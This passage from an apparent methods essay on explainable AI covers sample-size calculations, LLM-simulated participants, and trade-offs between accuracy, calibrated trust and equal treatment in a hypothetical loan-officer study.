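That makes about 6,100 decisions, or 305 officers, in each group and about 1,220 officers in the whole study. Statisticians developed this correction for trials that randomise whole clusters, such as school classes. In this study each officer is a cluster of 20 decisions. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, the correction also works for yes-or-no outcomes if all clusters are the same size.

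The number of officers needed depends heavily on the correlation. If the correlation were 0.2, each group would need about 750 officers. At 0.05, doubling each officer's cases to 40 would only reduce the number per group from 305 to about 230, and no number of cases could reduce it below about 155.

A study of this size would still be too small for the ethical criterion. Suppose officers approve about half of the applications, and the researchers want to detect a fall of 3 percentage points in the gap between approval rates for the male and female versions. This would take about 830 officers per group, because the researchers have to compare two differences instead of two averages. An officer's general strictness cancels out because she judges both men and women, but each of her two approval rates is based on only ten cases. With 305 officers per group, the study would have an 80 percent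 chance of detecting a change only if the gap moved by about 5 points.

Measures of reliance also use only some of the data. If the model is wrong about 4 of the 20 applications and an officer's first answer is right for 2 of those, her RSR (the share of right answers she keeps despite wrong advice) is calculated from only two decisions. The study could then reliably detect a change in RSR of about 8 points, which is enough to find a fall as large as the one in He and colleagues' loan experiment. But that experiment had only about 60 people per group and ten cases per person, so it could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 9 points or more.

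Testing three criteria also raises the chance of a false positive. If the explanation has no effect and the three tests are independent, the chance that at least one will wrongly show a benefit is 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single test. Naqvi and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when researchers plan several comparisons. Researchers who instead require a benefit on all three criteria are more likely to miss real benefits. Even if all three benefits are real and each independent test has 80 percent power, the chance of finding all of them is only 51 percent.

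The size of the effect matters more than any of this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who answered questions from a law school admission test were right 72.5 percent of the time with a language model's explanations and 48.5 percent with predictions alone. The explanations made them more likely to accept correct predictions (89 percent instead of 63) and to recover from wrong ones (48 percent instead of 28). By the formula above, about six people per group could detect that difference in accuracy. By contrast, *OpenHEXAI* (2024) calculated from its own experiments that a comparison of six conditions would need a sample of 154 on one dataset and 22,395 on another.

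Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For a bank, a difference of 3 percentage points would mean 30 more correct decisions in every 1,000. Naqvi and colleagues also advise treating published effects as upper limits, because small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate an effect.

Few researchers have done such calculations. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) examined 126 quantitative user studies of AI explanations published between 2012 and 2022, and found that 111 reported no power analysis. In the full sample of 220 quantitative and qualitative studies, 150 drew conclusions about people or users in general, and most of those gave no reason for their sample size.

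### Language models in place of officers

Recruiting more than a thousand loan officers would be expensive, so researchers may want to simulate them with language models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this practice. In the largest comparison, which covered 156 psychology and management studies, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. For a study that will most likely find a small effect or none, the second figure matters more than the first.

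Language models are worse at reproducing the effects that the ethical criterion depends on. The share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent on topics such as race and gender. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that they also reproduce interactions less well than simple effects. A change in the gap between men and women is an interaction, because the explanation affects decisions about men and women differently.

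Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether language models can replace people in experiments on reliance. In the original experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Wang and Hu compared these choices with those of language models across five subjects, including mathematics and law. The best model's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average, compared with an expected error of about 3.5 points from repeating the experiment with new people and 4.6 from assuming that the subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The strongest current models may do better, but confirming that would require human data.

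Researchers can combine simulated and real participants without biasing their estimates on average. Suppose a language model predicts that the officers in one group will be right 82 percent of the time, but they are right 76 percent of the time. If the model predicts 83 percent for 3,000 more simulated officers, the researchers subtract the 6-point error and estimate 77 percent. So far, this method only slightly reduces the number of real participants needed. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have. A similar gain here would reduce each group from 305 officers to about 270.

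Language models are more useful before the study begins. Hullman and colleagues suggest using them to find confusing instructions and to choose the most promising of many designs to test on people. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read simulated participants' reasoning to check whether people from different backgrounds would understand a question as intended. If a simulated officer took "likely to be right" to mean "likely to repay", researchers would find that flaw in the study at very little expense.

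### Better predictions of the model, worse detection of its mistakes

The three criteria may conflict. The best evidence comes from experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the prediction. The predictions in the main comparisons were identical, so only the presentation differed.

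In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who were shown how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. Yet on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

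One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. All the groups with a model overestimated the price compared with people without one, but the groups that could see the model's workings stayed closest to the bad prediction. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

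Two changes removed the difference. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard of the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. In the fourth, a message warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the workings did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

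Insight and calibrated trust thus conflicted when the model was presented in one way but not in others. Showing more of the model does not always bring insight either, since people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output.

The third experiment also suggests that giving first answers may make officers in the loan study more careful than they would be at work. If the bank's software will show the prediction immediately, the researchers need additional groups that give no first answers.

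### True explanations that make decisions worse

A faithful explanation could also reduce trust in a model that deserves it. Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 loans correctly, and a loan officer working alone would judge 75 correctly. They disagree on 25 loans, and the model is right on 20 of those. The officer has always followed the model, so she has also been right on 90. Then a chart accurately shows her that the model uses the time of day at which people apply. She finds this absurd, expects the model to be right only 70 percent of the time, and keeps her own answer in 10 of the 25 disagreements. If she chooses those 10 at random, on average she loses 8 correct answers, gains 2 and ends up with 84.

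She has gained an insight, but her trust is now 20 points too low and her decisions are worse. The bank could reduce the harm by showing the model's record next to the chart. Hiding the chart would be riskier. If the bank began processing applications in overnight batches, the time of day would no longer be informative, and an officer who knew that the model used it would have reason to be careful.

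The third kind of conflict is between equal treatment and accuracy. Suppose the model assesses 100 applications, each in a male and a female version. It approves 60 of the male versions but only 50 of the female versions, because it rejects 10 applications only when the applicant is a woman. An explanation shows an officer that the model is biased, but not which 10 applications the bias affected. To compensate, the officer approves 10 of the 50 rejected women at random.

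The approval rates are now equal, but on average she has found only 2 of the 10 women whom the model rejected because of their sex. The other 8 are still without a loan, and 8 other women now have one only because of their sex, so the number of decisions that depend on sex has risen from 10 to 16. Her decisions about women are also less accurate if 7 of those 10 women and 8 of the other 40 would have repaid, because she has typically approved 3 who would repay and 7 who would default.

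The problem here is the officer's remedy more than a conflict between the criteria. If she ran each woman's application through the model with the sex changed to male, she would approve exactly the 10 women it had rejected because of their sex. No decision would then depend on sex, and she would make 4 more right decisions. In the experiment with professors and teachers, people who saw gendered words highlighted also could not tell which advice to overrule.

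But sometimes the conflict is real. If only 3 of the 10 women would have repaid, the model's use of sex made it more accurate. Treating women as men would then lead to 4 fewer right decisions, and no better explanation could prevent that.

### The argument for a single score

If explanations are valuable only insofar as they improve decisions, as Guo and colleagues hold, the three criteria might be unnecessary, because one number, the explanation's effect on the quality of decisions, would already include everything that matters about them. The argument needs four premises:

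1. The purpose of giving someone an explanation is to improve a decision.
2. A utility function can score everything that matters about the decision, including unequal treatment.
3. Trust and insight matter only because of the decisions they change.
4. A study can measure how much the explanation changes the average score.

The first premise covers more than it seems to. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms by looking at their model's workings, which showed that it overpriced extra bathrooms. The display that hindered the participants therefore helped the researchers find a fault. Whether to repair a model is also a decision, so a single score could count this benefit, but only in a separate calculation for developers. The premise fails for the rejected applicant who is owed reasons even if the reasons change nothing.

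The second premise is true only if someone decides how bad unequal treatment is. When treating women as men removes 10 decisions that depend on sex and adds 4 errors, the score improves if each of those 10 decisions counts as more than 0.4 of an error. No experiment can determine that weight. Guo and colleagues' utility function would also have to include a second decision. It scores one action in one state, such as approving someone who will repay, but whether a woman was treated equally also depends on the decision she would have received as a man.

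The third premise is the most convincing. The officer who learned about the time of day gained insight, but it is hard to say how that helped anyone if no later decision improved. Trust that perfectly matches a model's accuracy also does no good if the officer never uses the model.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a study measures only the decisions it contains. A display that improves estimates of ordinary apartments by $5,000 but worsens estimates of odd ones by $100,000 would help on average if fewer than about 5 percent of apartments were odd. In the first apartment experiment, 2 of the 12 test apartments were odd, so the display would have looked harmful there even if it would have helped in most real neighbourhoods. The study of the loan officer would show the fall from 90 to 84 right decisions, but not the benefit of her caution after the bank changed its procedures.

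The argument shows that trust and insight have little value to a decision-maker apart from their effect on decisions, but researchers still have reason to measure them. If two explanations raise accuracy equally but only one lets officers predict what the model will do, that one is more likely to stay useful when the applicants or the model change.

### How to choose between explanations

Suppose the loan study compared two explanations with the prediction alone:

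| Explanation | Change in accuracy | Change in the gap between male and female versions |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 points | +3 points |
| B | +1 point | −3 points |

With a single score, the bank has to decide how many points of accuracy a one-point gap is worth. Explanation A scores higher if it is worth less than half a point, and B scores higher if it is worth more. This method forces the bank to state the trade-off openly, but it also allows a large enough gain in accuracy to make up for any amount of discrimination.

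Minimum thresholds prevent that. If the bank requires an explanation to do at least as well as the prediction alone on every criterion, A fails and B passes. But thresholds count a narrow miss the same as a wide one, and nobody has established where to set them. They also require precise measurements. With 305 officers per group, the margin of error for a change in the gap is about 3.5 points either way, so a study that found no change could not rule out a harm as large as A's.

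A third approach is to choose the criteria according to who will use the explanation and for what. Stumpf and colleagues favour this because one explanation can rarely do best on every criterion. They would test explanations for developers by measuring whether experts' corrections improve the model more when the experts see explanations. They say explanations for auditors should be faithful, be similar for similar cases, and cover as many cases as possible. In hiring, Stumpf and colleagues expect counterfactuals to be most useful to applicants, and feature attributions to managers and watchdogs.

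This would settle the conflict in the apartment experiments, since developers could see the model's workings while buyers got a warning about unusual apartments. But the choice between A and B would remain, because the same officer has to be both accurate and fair. A company whose explanation failed to improve decisions could also abuse this approach by claiming afterwards that the explanation was meant for auditors, so researchers should name the user, the purpose and the main measure before they collect data.

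The three methods work best as successive steps. The bank first decides that the explanation is for loan officers, which makes accuracy and equal treatment the main measures. It then sets a limit on unequal treatment that no gain in accuracy can override. Finally, it uses a single score to compare the explanations that meet the limit. Explanation A would fail the second step, but an auditor could still prefer it if it showed more faithfully how the model treats women.
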